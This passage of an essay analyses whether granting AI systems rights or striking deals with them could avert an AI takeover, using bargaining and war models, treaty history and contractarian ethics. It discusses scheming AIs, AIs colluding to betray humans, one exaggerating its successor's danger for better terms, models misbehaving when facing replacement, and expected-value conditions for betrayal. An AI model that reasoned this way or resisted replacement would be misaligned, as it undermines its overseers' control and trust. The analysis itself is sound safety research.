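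Salib and Goldstein regard contract, property and tort rights as the core of the package. The right to sue would give an AI much of the protection that wellbeing rights aim at, since a human who destroyed it would have to pay. Their advice on other rights depends only on what would make humans safer:

| Right | Their view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suing over carelessness | Perhaps unnecessary | A very capable AI might be able to protect itself from careless people |
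| Voting and other political rights | No firm view | They may mainly move money between groups, but could also protect an AI's property from ruinous taxes |
| Improving itself | Likely to make humans less safe | A sudden gain in power would upset the balance that makes peace worthwhile |
| Copying itself | Likely to make humans less safe | AI systems could soon outnumber humans and act together |
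| Full privacy | Likely to make humans less safe | Humans could not judge how powerful an AI had become |

On political rights, they point out that foreigners and foreign companies can usually rely on their contracts even though they can't vote. Governments rarely tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would also destroy the gains from dealing with them. This could partly reassure an AI, but foreign companies also have home governments that can complain or retaliate on their behalf.

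The package leaves an AI with much less freedom than a person has, and the restrictions that keep it from becoming too strong also weaken its reason to keep the peace. It could earn money but not spend it on becoming more intelligent without permission. If its goals required more intelligence or many copies of itself, the forbidden purchases might be the ones it wanted most. Each exchange would then be worth less to it, so it would take more exchanges to outweigh what it could gain by attacking.

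### How powerful the AI can be

Salib and Goldstein designed their model for AI systems of moderate power, meaning roughly human ability with wide margins on either side. Such a system might win a war against humans but would run a real risk of losing. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, so it needs no incentive to keep the peace. A high-power system can reliably defeat humans and may need nothing from them. Salib and Goldstein write "We are dead either way" about the case where the first AI that humans consider for rights is already this powerful.

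They illustrate the value of peace with an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both are better off with any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

By the same calculation, the share humans can secure shrinks as the capability gap widens. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only a thousandth of all resources. The AI can expect to get about 98.9% of all resources by fighting, so peace is still possible, but only if humans accept about 1.1% or less. If the AI is certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, the threat of war gives it no reason to leave humans anything.

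Humans could improve their bargaining position. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system for shutting down rogue AI wouldn't have to be perfect. If it cut the AI's chance of winning a conflict from 99% to 90%, humans could demand a share of about 10%. But they would have to keep such defences working as the AI got better at defeating them.

Being more intelligent than humans doesn't by itself make an AI a high-power system in this sense. It might still gain from human work, as long as that work is worth more to it than human upkeep. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI would have to be very powerful to win a war with almost no risk or damage. Either reason for restraint might still hold after AI surpasses humans at every task.

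But a superintelligence that expected to become even stronger could keep trading with humans until a war would do it little harm. The rights humans had granted it would then give it no reason to hold back.

AI systems might still want a legal system, because many of them trading with one another would need secure property and enforceable contracts. Some people hope that they would also respect human property to avoid weakening the rules they all relied on. But AI systems could make a clear exception for humans and still trust each other, which is also a weakness in the hope that a pact among AIs would include us. Salib and Goldstein concede that neither humans nor AI systems can credibly promise not to capture the institutions that enforce their contracts. A superintelligence would be able to rewrite the law that protected us.

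### Could rights make AI systems more dangerous?

An AI with money could buy computers, weapons or political influence. Peace might then give it time to grow strong enough to easily win a war that humans would have had a fair chance of winning earlier.

Salib and Goldstein reply that this requires a moderately powerful AI to use its rights to become so much stronger that it has nothing to fear or gain from humans. In their model, rights can't make war more likely, because war is practically certain without them. At worst, rights delay the war and make it harder for humans to win.

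The strength of this reply depends on how certain war is without rights. Suppose humans would lose half of all wars with an AI of moderate power. If war is certain without rights, humans have a 50% chance of defeat, so granting rights is better if the AI has less than a 50% chance of later growing strong enough to defeat them. But if the chance of war without rights is only 20%, humans have a 10% chance of defeat, and granting rights is better only if the chance of the AI later growing that strong is below 10%. Anyone who doubts that present law leads to war should therefore be much more cautious about the proposal.

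Low-power systems raise a similar problem. Salib and Goldstein are too quick to conclude that giving rights to a system humans can easily control would do little harm. They say a system that needed only some extra money to become dangerous was probably never easy to control, since it might have persuaded people to help it or copied itself across the internet. But a company might be able to contain an AI that has no bank account and no right to hire anyone, and fail to contain the same AI once it has both.

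Salib and Goldstein's main safeguard is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, or from spending money on weapons and political influence. It could also require them to keep records of how they used their computers and to show regulators copies of their internal settings. Ordinary damages would be too small, because an AI that secretly made itself stronger might not have hurt anyone yet. They would instead base the penalty on how much the offence helped the AI escape human control. This could work while courts could still collect the penalty, but it would fail against an AI that had already escaped.

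### AI systems could come to own nearly everything

Matthew Barnett argues less formally for a similar policy in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. If AI systems want autonomy, he argues, giving them a lawful way to get it reduces their reason to use deception or force. Critics fear that even if this prevented a violent takeover, humans would still lose control of the economy peacefully.

This could happen quickly. Suppose AI systems begin with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while human wealth grows by 3%. AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 30 years and about 99% after 60.

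After 60 years, humans in this example would be almost six times as rich as they were at the start, and many people would prefer that to a war. But their safety depends on relative power as well as income. With 1% of the world's wealth, they might be unable to pay for defences or enforce the laws that protected what they had left. Humans could tax AI systems or limit what those systems owned, but each measure would also reduce what AI systems gained from peace.

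Trade might also end before then if human work lost its value to AI systems. To delay this, Salib and Goldstein suggest limiting AI progress at tasks humans still do better, and helping people learn new skills or even enhance their brains. They also expect AI systems to invest in making people more productive, as American companies invest in factories and workers abroad. But companies do this only while it is cheaper than the alternatives, and building a robot might be cheaper for an AI than making a person more productive.

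### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein think humans should grant the rights before any AI reaches moderate power, and perhaps as soon as AI systems can use them to their own advantage. An AI that makes foolish bargains might be better off without the right to make them. Most American states let children cancel their contracts for a similar reason.

One worry about granting AI systems rights early is that humans might be unable to reverse the decision. Salib and Goldstein answer that if AI systems did something frightening, such as trying and failing to take over, people would probably unite against them and withdraw their rights.

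This answer weakens the rest of their case. The rights keep the peace only if AI systems expect to keep them, but a law-abiding AI could lose its rights because of what a different AI had done. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to prepare for war while it was still trading peacefully. Humans would have to keep the power to withdraw rights from an AI that attacked them, while convincing every other AI that they would use that power only against attackers.

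## Agreements made before the balance of power shifts

Humans would bargain with early AI systems from a position of strength, but they would need the agreement most after losing that strength. A weak AI can promise to respect human rights forever, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong. Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight while they can still win. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later be able and willing to break it.

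Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to explain why a declining state might start a war even if neither side had misjudged the other's strength or motives. War destroys things, so some peaceful division always leaves both sides better off than fighting. But the rising state will want a new division once it has risen. In Fearon's model, the declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

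### A war over two prizes

Suppose humans and an AI have to divide one prize today and another tomorrow, each worth 1. Humans would win a war today with a probability of 0.8, and the winner would keep both prizes. If fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2, the expected payoff from war is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 for humans and 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.2 for the AI. Both would do better if humans took today's prize and the two sides split tomorrow's equally, since humans would then get 1.5 and the AI 0.5.

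But suppose humans' chance of winning drops to 0.1 tomorrow, when one prize is left and a war would cost each side 0.1. The AI could then get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it won't settle for the half it promised and will leave humans at most 0.2. Even if humans take all of today's prize, peace is worth at most 1.2 to them, which is less than they expect from fighting today, so they fight.

If humans' chance of winning drops only to 0.6, the AI could get just 0.3 by fighting tomorrow, so it could credibly promise to leave humans 0.7. Peace would then be worth up to 1.7 to humans.

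| Humans' chance of winning tomorrow | AI's gain from fighting tomorrow | Most that peace is worth to humans | What war today is worth to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Peace is therefore possible only if humans' chance of winning a war tomorrow is at least 0.3, and even that threshold assumes a generous AI. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands and leaves the other side only what it would get from a war. Peace is then worth 1.5 to humans if their chance tomorrow is 0.6, which is still better than war, but only 1.2 if their chance is 0.3.

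### Why the speed of the shift matters

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. Powell measures each side's power by what it could secure by fighting. The surplus from peace is what would be left over if each side received that amount. Bargaining breaks down if one side's power grows by more than this surplus in a single period. In the example, humans could secure 1.4 today and the AI 0.2, which leaves a surplus of 0.4. The AI's power then rises to 0.8. That increase of 0.6 is more than the surplus, so the two sides fight.

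A slower shift gives humans more time to collect the benefits of peace. Suppose there are ten prizes, one per period, and each side in a war loses the equivalent of a tenth of the remaining prizes, as in the two-prize example. Humans start with a 0.8 chance of winning, so war at the outset is worth 7 to them. If their chance falls to 0.1 after the first period, peace is worth at most 2.8. If it instead falls in equal steps and reaches 0.1 only in the tenth period, peace is worth up to about 7.5, which is more than war, so peace can hold. Humans could take all of the first four prizes and then a shrinking share of each later one, ending with a fifth of the last.

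Peace is still fragile in the slow version. If humans expected the AI to leave them only what they could win by fighting in the second period, peace would be worth 6.6 to them and they would attack at the start. Even if peace holds, the AI ends up taking most of the prize, so going slowly can prevent a war without securing anyone's rights.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of task AI systems can complete 80% of the time doubles about every four months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. If military power grew at anything like that rate, there would be little time for renegotiation.

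Powell also describes how agents can have a reason to fight without a sudden shift in power, because permanent defence can use up more resources than war. Suppose humans can keep their chance at 0.6 only by using 0.2 on defences in each period, and a war today would end the need for defences. Peace is then worth at most 1.3 to humans, so they fight.

These examples treat humans as one party, but the same fear could set them against each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to governments and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. A state about to gain that advantage could not credibly promise not to use it against its rivals.

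Humans might also do nothing, because they are divided or haven't noticed how quickly their chances are falling. They would then end up with the kind of peace that the declining state in Fearon's model goes to war to avoid.

### Treaties with a rising power

The history of treaties between the United States and American Indian tribes gives some idea of a peace made before the balance of power shifts. In 1790 the federal government had little money and hardly any army. It worried that tribes would ally with European powers, and it had concluded that buying their land was cheaper than seizing it. Over the next century it became far stronger than any tribe.

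In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling traced how treaty terms changed over time. He digitised almost 600 documents from 1784 to 1911 and used a computer to compare their wording. The main differences between them fit on a single scale from mild to harsh terms, with harsher documents requiring tribes to give up more land and resources. Spirling placed the documents on this scale partly by using what historians already knew about some typical treaties.

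*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) explains that treaties became harsher in the 1820s, when a stronger United States could drive harder bargains with weaker tribes. Spirling was testing the effect of a reform in 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with tribes and so gave the House of Representatives more say in later agreements. He found that the reform had little effect.

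We would expect this from the two-prize example, but power wasn't the only thing changing. The settler population was growing quickly and wanted more land. Supreme Court decisions in 1823 and 1831 weakened the tribes' legal standing, and in 1830 Congress passed a law to move tribes west of the Mississippi. Later treaties also dealt with different tribes and different land. These explanations are hard to separate from relative power, because a government that still feared the tribes might have restrained its settlers and been slower to remove the tribes.

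The scale also measures what the documents required, which could differ from what happened. In 1851, more than a hundred Native nations in California signed eighteen treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost their land without compensation. One of California's senators argued that the reservations contained valuable minerals, and that the whole army could not keep miners out once digging became profitable. Even a government that meant to honor the treaties might have been unable to keep its own citizens off the land.

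Spirling concludes that specific institutions make little difference to the weaker party when the other side's power is overwhelming, but the study supports a narrower claim. The reform of 1871 changed which American politicians approved the agreements, and all of those politicians represented the stronger side. The reform gave the tribes no new way to make the United States keep the agreements, so it provides little evidence about institutions that would.

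### Ways to bind a rising agent

A device that bound the AI's future self could rescue the bargain, even if it weren't certain to work. In the example where humans' chance falls to 0.1, suppose the AI promises them half of tomorrow's prize, and they get 0.2 if the promise fails. Peace is then better for them than war if they think the promise is at least two-thirds likely to hold. If the AI promises them 0.7, they need only be 40% confident. But they need evidence for that confidence, so the value of a device depends on what they can check.

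#### Programs that read each other's code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and the programs can read one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players do this, each gets a payoff of 3. A player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the two never meet again.

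Humans relying on an AI's code to guarantee an agreement would have to verify that the AI would run the code they had read, that it couldn't replace that code later, and that none of its copies were running different code. Two short programs are easy to compare, but a modern AI system consists mostly of billions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can reliably tell from them how it will behave in a new situation. Humans also have no code to show the AI in return.

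*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests that highly capable AIs could make commitments to each other by changing their own source code, which might help them side with one another against humans. Transparent code also wouldn't guarantee fair terms, because Tennenholtz's result, like the folk theorem, allows very unequal outcomes.

#### Goals that survive self-modification

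An AI could also make itself want to keep the promise. An agent that valued human rights would have a reason to go on valuing them as it rewrote itself, because a successor that didn't value them would protect them less. This would be the best protection for the weak, since it wouldn't depend on anyone's ability to punish the AI afterwards.

It is also the hardest to verify. Humans would have to know that the AI really had the goal, that it would still understand "rights" in the same way after becoming far more intelligent, and that every copy and successor would inherit the goal. Good behaviour is weak evidence while the AI has little power, because an AI that planned to break its promise later would behave well too.

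#### Third parties that hold assets

Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its future strength. In the example, the AI gets only 0.2 from a war today. If it gave up enough strength to keep humans' chance tomorrow at 0.4, peace would be worth up to 1.5 to them, and the AI could be sure of at least 0.5. European states that won territory sometimes did something similar by letting their rivals make compensating gains.

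An AI might likewise give a third party control of computer chips and power stations. Humans would have to verify how much the AI had handed over and that it had no hidden reserves. This would be much easier than inspecting its goals, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. But these inspections would not detect an AI growing stronger by learning to do more with the same number of chips.

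The third party must also be able to keep what it holds. A human institution could protect it only while the AI was too weak to take it. A second superintelligence might be strong enough, but humans would have to verify that it was loyal to them, which would be as hard as it was with the first.

#### Agreements in stages

Two sides that don't trust each other can divide a large exchange into small ones and complete each before starting the next. Humans might give an AI more freedom one step at a time, and before each new step they would only have to check that it had kept its latest promise. A weak party can often do this, at least when the promise is to do something visible, like deliver a vaccine or shut down a data centre.

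This works only if no single step shifts power too far. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. If small concessions always cause small changes in power, the states never fight. If the next concession would hand over a mountain pass and cause a sudden jump in power, they may fight before making it. Powell shows that when war destroys a fifth of everything at stake and both sides are very patient, a jump of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to ensure war. For humans, the equivalent concession might be letting an AI redesign itself or run the factories that make its chips.

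The weaker side does not do well in the peaceful version of the model either. The state making the demands asks for as much as it can at every stage, leaving the other side indifferent between fighting and giving in. Humans who checked each step carefully might still end up with very little, even if the AI kept every promise.

### Deals with early AI systems

Some AI systems may also soon lose bargaining power. An early system could be dangerous now, but its makers will soon replace it with a better one. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes paying such systems to admit that they are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with ours, and to work with humans. A schemer is an AI so misaligned that it conspires against us. One powerful enough to take over would probably refuse the deal, but an early schemer might have no better option.

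The essay, published on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, opens with a scenario set in March 2028. A company has automated software engineering with AI agents, each about ten times as productive as the people they replaced. Its safety team is hurrying to prepare for the next model and has no idea whether the current one is scheming. An honest answer from the current model would be very useful to the team.

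*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, which argues its case strongly on purpose to provoke disagreement, works out when such an AI should cooperate. Simplified, the condition is

value of payment × chance humans win anyway > extra value of takeover × chance its betrayal decides the outcome.

The "extra value" is how much more the AI would get from a takeover than from the payment. Suppose it values a takeover by AIs at 100 and the payment at 10, so the extra value is 90, and humans have a 60% chance of winning even if it betrays them. The left side is 60% of 10, or 6. If its betrayal has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, the right side is 0.9 and it should cooperate. At 10%, the right side is 9 and it should betray them. The limit is about 7%, and an AI that could take over by itself would be far above that.

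Other AIs might also offer the AI a reward for betraying humans. If they offered 15, and the AI expected them to deliver it whenever humans lost, the offer would add 6 to the right side and outbid the humans even at 1%.

Humans could make cooperation more likely by training successive models to start with different goals. If the AI then valued a takeover by its successors at only 20, the right side could not exceed 4, and the AI should cooperate no matter how much its betrayal mattered. A reader of Redwood Research's blog doubted that the goals would differ and asked for evidence that two misaligned AIs would be unlikely to want the same thing.

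Payment would work best with an AI that could be satisfied. A trillion dollars might give some systems everything they wanted, leaving them nothing more to gain from a takeover. One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that the possibility of such systems makes the case for deals extremely strong. An AI that always wanted more would demand a much larger share and might reject any offer humans were willing to make.

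Humans also have to know what the AI wants. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that it is hard to discuss deals with an AI without treating it as a creature with preferences, and nobody knows whether current systems are conscious. A deal doesn't require consciousness, since a system with stable goals could respond to an offer without feeling anything. But if an AI's stated wishes changed with the wording of a question, there would be nothing definite to offer it.

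#### Whether the AI could believe us

The largest payments would come after humans had made advanced AI safe and become very rich. By then humans would no longer need the early system's help, so they would be the ones with an incentive to break the agreement. Wellbeing rights have the same weakness, because humans would gain by withdrawing them.

Supporters answer that a very rich civilization could keep its promise with a small share of its wealth, and that many of the people who made it might still be alive. Companies could also set money aside now to compensate any AI that admitted to being misaligned, which would establish a record of keeping their word. Anything the AI received immediately would have to be safe, such as computing time in a secure environment or a donation to a cause it cared about. These are reasonable grounds for some trust, though a record of keeping small promises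 is limited evidence that people would keep a very large one.

An AI also has little ability to check what humans tell it. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden wants humans to be able to make credible promises to AIs, but warns that AIs are very vulnerable because humans have so much control over them. Developers often test models in invented situations, so a model may reasonably suspect that an offer is a test. Companies could adopt a special phrase that they never use in tests, but the model would still have to believe that they had kept to this rule.

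Independent trustees could hold the money and act for the AI. The AI would then have to trust the trustees more than the company. This works better than asking a third party to restrain a superintelligence, because human courts can still enforce a trust against a human company. But the AI would learn about the trustees mainly from information humans gave it.

Humans also have trouble verifying what an AI tells them. Readers of Redwood Research's blog also objected that an AI could exaggerate the danger of its successor to get better terms and make developers stop work unnecessarily. Developers could pay a little for a confession and much more for evidence they could test, but then an AI that had only suspicions about its successor would have little to offer.

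*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends focusing on deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, instead of trying to make long-term promises more credible. This avoids much of the commitment problem, but it also excludes the very large rewards that might tempt an AI with long-term ambitions.

None of these deals would bind a later superintelligence, but humans might still benefit from paying a weaker system for honest work while its successor's goals are undecided. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* offers a guess that such payments are 100 to 1,000 times less important than giving AI systems the right goals.

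#### What companies have promised their models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a few promises of this sort in November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. It promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. One of its reasons was safety, because Claude models had misbehaved in some tests when they faced replacement.

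In early 2026 Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 but kept it available to paying users, which went further than the promise required.

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of models it retires is fairly credible, because storing them takes few resources and the company has little to gain by deleting them. However, a model cannot check whether its weights still exist, and the promise lasts only as long as the company does. The promise would reassure a model that feared permanent deletion, but a model that wanted to achieve something in the world would benefit only if someone ran it again, which Anthropic has not promised to do for every retired model.

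## Which beings would be covered

Anthropic made its promises partly for safety, and without knowing whether its models can feel anything. Any rule that an agent adopts for its own security could likewise protect things that feel nothing, without covering every creature that suffers. The proposal, however, is that a superintelligence would protect sentient beings in general.

Adult humans can retaliate, trade, make promises and feel. A chicken can suffer, but it can't retaliate effectively or keep a bargain. A future AI might keep every bargain but feel nothing. The ability to retaliate or bargain also matters less as the capability gap widens. Humans can harm and trade with one another, but a superintelligence might have as little reason to fear humans or bargain with them as humans have to fear or bargain with chickens.

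| Reason for restraint | Beings that a strong agent has reason to spare |
|---|---|
| Retaliation | Those who could still do damage after a surprise attack |
| Pacts among the powerful | Those whose removal would upset the balance of power |
| Trade | Those whose work is worth more than their upkeep and the land they occupy |
| Legal rights and binding agreements | Those who can keep a promise and notice when the other side breaks one |
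| Insurance | Those whom stronger agents want to see protected |
| Simulated tests and correlated decisions | Those whom the simulators or distant agents care about |

Retaliation, pacts, trade and agreements give a strong agent no reason to grant rights to a being that can feel but can't fight back or bargain. The being might still be useful, as a dairy cow is, but its owner would decide how it lived. Insurance, tests and correlated decisions could protect it, but only if someone powerful elsewhere cares about feeling. As Carlsmith notes in *Being nicer than Clippy*, game theory works the same way whether or not the players are conscious.

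### Why a wide rule might be safer

The best argument for protecting beings that can feel but can't threaten or bargain is that a superintelligence might end up in the same position. A far more capable agent might find its threats harmless and its promises useless. The superintelligence would then want that agent to follow a rule that protects beings with nothing to offer.

A superintelligence also can't be sure which trait a stronger agent will look for. Carlsmith imagines aliens who decide that humans aren't "schmonscious" because our minds lack some precise structure that the aliens consider essential. A superintelligence that spared only minds like its own might meet a stronger agent that applied the same rule and excluded it.

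We can adapt the insurance condition to this case. As before, *p* is the chance of meeting a stronger agent, *q* the chance that this agent knows the record and acts on it, *d* the discount factor and *L* the loss from selfish treatment. Let *u* be the chance that the stronger agent would see the superintelligence as a being that can only feel. Sparing such beings then pays if

p × u × q × d × L ≥ the cost of sparing them.

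If *p* is 10%, *u* is 20%, *q* is 5%, and *d* and *L* are both 1, the superintelligence should sacrifice up to 1/1,000 of its resources to spare them. If *u* is instead 1%, it should sacrifice at most 1/20,000.

A superintelligence might well think *u* is small. It would know it can make agreements, and it might expect most stronger agents to value that ability. It might also believe it feels nothing, in which case a rule for sentient beings wouldn't protect it. It would do better to promote a rule for anything with goals, which would protect humans but might leave out simple animals.

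A wider rule would also restrict the superintelligence more, because each additional qualifying trait brings in more beings. A rule that covered insects would restrict almost any use of land. At some point, the extra safety would no longer be worth what the superintelligence gave up for it, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the rule would cover humans before reaching that point.

### Those with nothing to bargain with

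Philosophers have long disagreed about what justice requires for those who can't contribute. Hume thought we would owe no justice to creatures who could never make us feel their resentment. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier treated morality as the limits that self-interested agents would accept in a bargain because each gains from the others' cooperation. He accepted that such a morality excludes animals and people born with disabilities that prevent them from ever contributing.

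Gauthier gives more protection to weak parties who do have something to offer. He requires bargainers to set aside any gains from preying on each other. In the earlier example of a strong agent with 1,000 units of resources and a weak one with 1, the weak agent would therefore enter negotiations with its 1 unit instead of nothing. But this requirement applies only between parties who expect to gain by cooperating, so a superintelligence that needed nothing from humans would have no reason to observe it.

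Modern contractarians such as Gauthier treat the contract as a hypothetical agreement, so who is covered depends on whom self-interested agents would have reason to protect. If the contract protected only those who could sign it, small children and people in comas would be excluded too, as the philosopher Eggers points out.

Peter Vanderschraaf tried to show in *Strategic Justice* that able agents could have reason to protect people who will never contribute. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, examines his answer to the charge that theories of mutual advantage fail such people. A simple example shows how a rule that protects them could be stable. Suppose that in every period each able agent helps another at a loss of 1, receives help worth 3, and helps someone who can never help anyone at a further loss of 1. An able agent that refuses to give either kind of help receives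 none in future. An agent that keeps the rule gets 1 per period, and an agent that refuses everyone gets 3 once and then nothing. Keeping the rule is therefore better if the discount factor is above two thirds.

However, a rule that left out the helpless would also be stable, and would give each able agent 2 per period instead of 1. The essay *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the claim that such theories can't protect the vulnerable from the claim that they don't guarantee protection. An example of a stable protective rule answers only the first claim. A superintelligence choosing between the two rules would have a selfish reason to leave out the helpless, so the lack of a guarantee is the greater problem in that case.

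#### All humans but no animals

In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue* (1992), Carruthers tries to include every human while leaving out animals. He sees moral rules as those that rational agents would agree on to govern their dealings with one another. These agents would choose rules to protect themselves, so only rational agents would have direct rights.

Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended animal rights, objected to a well-known version of this idea by John Rawls. In Rawls's version, the agents choose rules without knowing their own talents or social position. Regan argued that they could just as well choose without knowing their species, and would then protect animals too. Carruthers replies that this ignores where morality comes from. He thinks people have a sense of morality because justifying their actions to each other helped our species survive.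 In his view, a contract that ignored the difference between rational agents and other animals would therefore no longer explain why anyone should care about morality.

This reply is weaker against the insurance argument, because a superintelligence really wouldn't know how a stronger agent would classify it, whereas Rawls's agents only pretend not to know who they are.

Babies and people with severe dementia aren't rational agents, but Carruthers includes them, partly because no sharp line separates them from other people, so rules that excluded some humans would be open to abuse. The line between humans and animals is much easier to see. If AIs wrote the rules, this argument might not protect humans, because the clearest line might put all humans on the same side as the animals.

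Carruthers also considers whether animals could have indirect protection because many people care about them. Owners of a beautiful old building may have a duty not to deface it, out of respect for the people who enjoy it, but they can alter it to make it habitable if it is their only home. Protection for animals would likewise give way to any important human interest, and it would apply mainly to suffering in public. People upset by what happens on factory farms could be told not to think about it.

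Humans might have this kind of protection if a few powerful AIs were fond of us. The other AIs would avoid harming us when doing so would offend those few, but could otherwise treat us as they liked.

#### Justice without mutual advantage

Martha Nussbaum rejects mutual advantage as the basis of justice in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argues that social contract theories conflate the question of who makes the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. Rational agents may have to write the rules, but they can write them for others. In her view, people with severe disabilities and animals are entitled to the chance to live with the dignity suited to their kind, whether or not anyone gains from giving it to them.

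Nussbaum's account of what the strong owe the weak is more attractive than Gauthier's. But it can't replace the security argument, which is supposed to work on an agent that doesn't care what it owes. Gauthier and Nussbaum agree that self-interest alone would leave some beings out, and Nussbaum treats that as a reason to base justice on something else.

### What farmed animals show

Farming is the largest existing case of strong beings deciding how to treat beings that can't bargain with them. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, or almost eleven for every person alive. The total rose about 1.85% from 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%.

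Most of these animals were chickens. The figure leaves out fish, which the United Nations counts only by weight. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* explains that it also leaves out deaths before slaughter and the male chicks that the egg industry kills. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reports estimates that between 211 million and 339 million farmed fish are killed each day. Including them would roughly double the total.

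Most people dislike cruelty, and many countries have laws against it, but the number of land animals slaughtered has risen for sixty years, so sympathy alone is weak protection. The treatment of animals also bears on the insurance argument. Humans have reason to fear stronger agents, including AIs they are building, yet hardly anyone has given up meat in the hope that a superintelligence will treat humans well in return.

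A superintelligence might still treat humans better than people treat farmed animals. People get food, income and pleasure from farming, so giving it up can seem a large sacrifice. An AI that could spare humans by giving up a millionth of its resources would face an easier choice. Most people have also never considered the insurance argument, and one person who stops eating meat hardly changes how humanity as a whole treats animals, whereas a superintelligence could decide for itself how it treats weaker beings. People do protect some animals, such as pets and wildlife in national parks, often at their own expense.

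We can't infer what a superintelligence would want from how humans treat farmed animals. It could have a use for the land we live on even if it had no use for us as food. It might also treat us well for reasons that have no parallel in farming, such as values it learned from human writing.

### What a baseline could contain

People kill most chickens young, but chickens are in no danger of extinction, so a rule against wiping out a species would do little to protect its members. A baseline could instead give each individual four protections. Salib and Goldstein propose going much further, with rights to make contracts, own property and sue.

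| Protection | What a strong agent could still do if this were the only one |
|---|---|
| No destruction | Keep people in cages |
| A minimum of resources | Feed people well and kill them later |
| No forced alteration of the mind | Confine people who remained free to hate it |
| Freedom to leave | Take everything people needed to survive elsewhere |

Even all four together would leave loopholes. The strong agent could prevent births until nobody was left, or persuade people so skilfully that their consent to having their minds altered meant little.

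The protections also differ in how much the strong must give up. They would forgo less than a billionth of the Sun's output by leaving Earth its sunlight. Granting freedom to leave could require them to give up far more, because people who moved out of a superintelligence's reach might build a rival to it. An agent that adopted the baseline for its own security would then have the same reason to drop the freedom to leave.

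Turchin suggests both a more generous standard for humans and a wider one for everyone. His "minimal benevolence", which covers only humans, would prevent death and unbearable suffering, make it possible to cure ageing, and let people do as they wished within those limits. The AI would not rewrite anyone's mind against their will, and most people now alive would have to agree that the result was a good world. Turchin describes it as the present world without its worst features, but preventing death would require constant help, whereas a right not to be destroyed only requires others to refrain from harm.

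Turchin's "general benevolence" extends to any being, including animals, aliens and other AIs. He compares it to unconditional love. It would mean respecting others' lives and values, looking for solutions to conflicts that benefit both sides, and helping others live longer, since almost any goal requires staying alive. This avoids the danger of leaving someone off a list of covered beings, but it is much less definite. Helping a lion live longer means more antelopes die, and respecting both animals' goals doesn't settle which should prevail.

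Turchin thinks general benevolence would be more reliable because it is sincere, whereas an AI that was kind only for practical reasons would stop as soon as its peers could no longer control it. However, his message to future AIs relies mostly on practical reasons. He asks them to imitate benevolence with about a millionth of their resources because it would improve their chances of survival, so if they agreed, humans would get the less reliable kind of benevolence.

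### Copying, pausing and slowing a mind

The four protections are harder to define for digital minds, including both AIs and any future copies of human brains running on computers.

If every copy of a mind had a right to a minimum of resources, anyone could claim more resources by making copies. A mind that doubled its numbers every day would outnumber ten billion humans after 34 days. Sharing one minimum among all the copies would prevent this, but each copy would soon have too little to run on. The rule might have to limit copying, or make whoever creates a copy responsible for its upkeep.

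Copying also makes destruction harder to define. In his message, Turchin tells AIs not to fear being switched off, because their owners have other copies with the same goals. By that reasoning, a superintelligence could delete a billion digital humans as long as it kept one copy of each, even if the deleted copies had months of experiences that the remaining ones lacked. One advocate of rights for all minds imagines billions of robots running copies of the same human mind. Each works for twenty hours, after which the system erases its memories of the shift and starts it again, so none lives for more than a day even though no mind is deleted from storage.

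A superintelligence could also pause a mind without deleting anything. The mind would notice no gap, but if the pause lasted a thousand years, everyone it knew might be gone. Slowing a mind down could have much the same effect. At a millionth of its normal speed, it would experience about 32 seconds in a year and couldn't object or defend its interests in time. The same advocate suggests guaranteeing each mind a minimum amount of computing, such as a trillion operations per second. But an amount that is plenty for a simple mind might be far too little for a complex one, so guaranteeing a minimum speed relative to the outside world could protect minds better.

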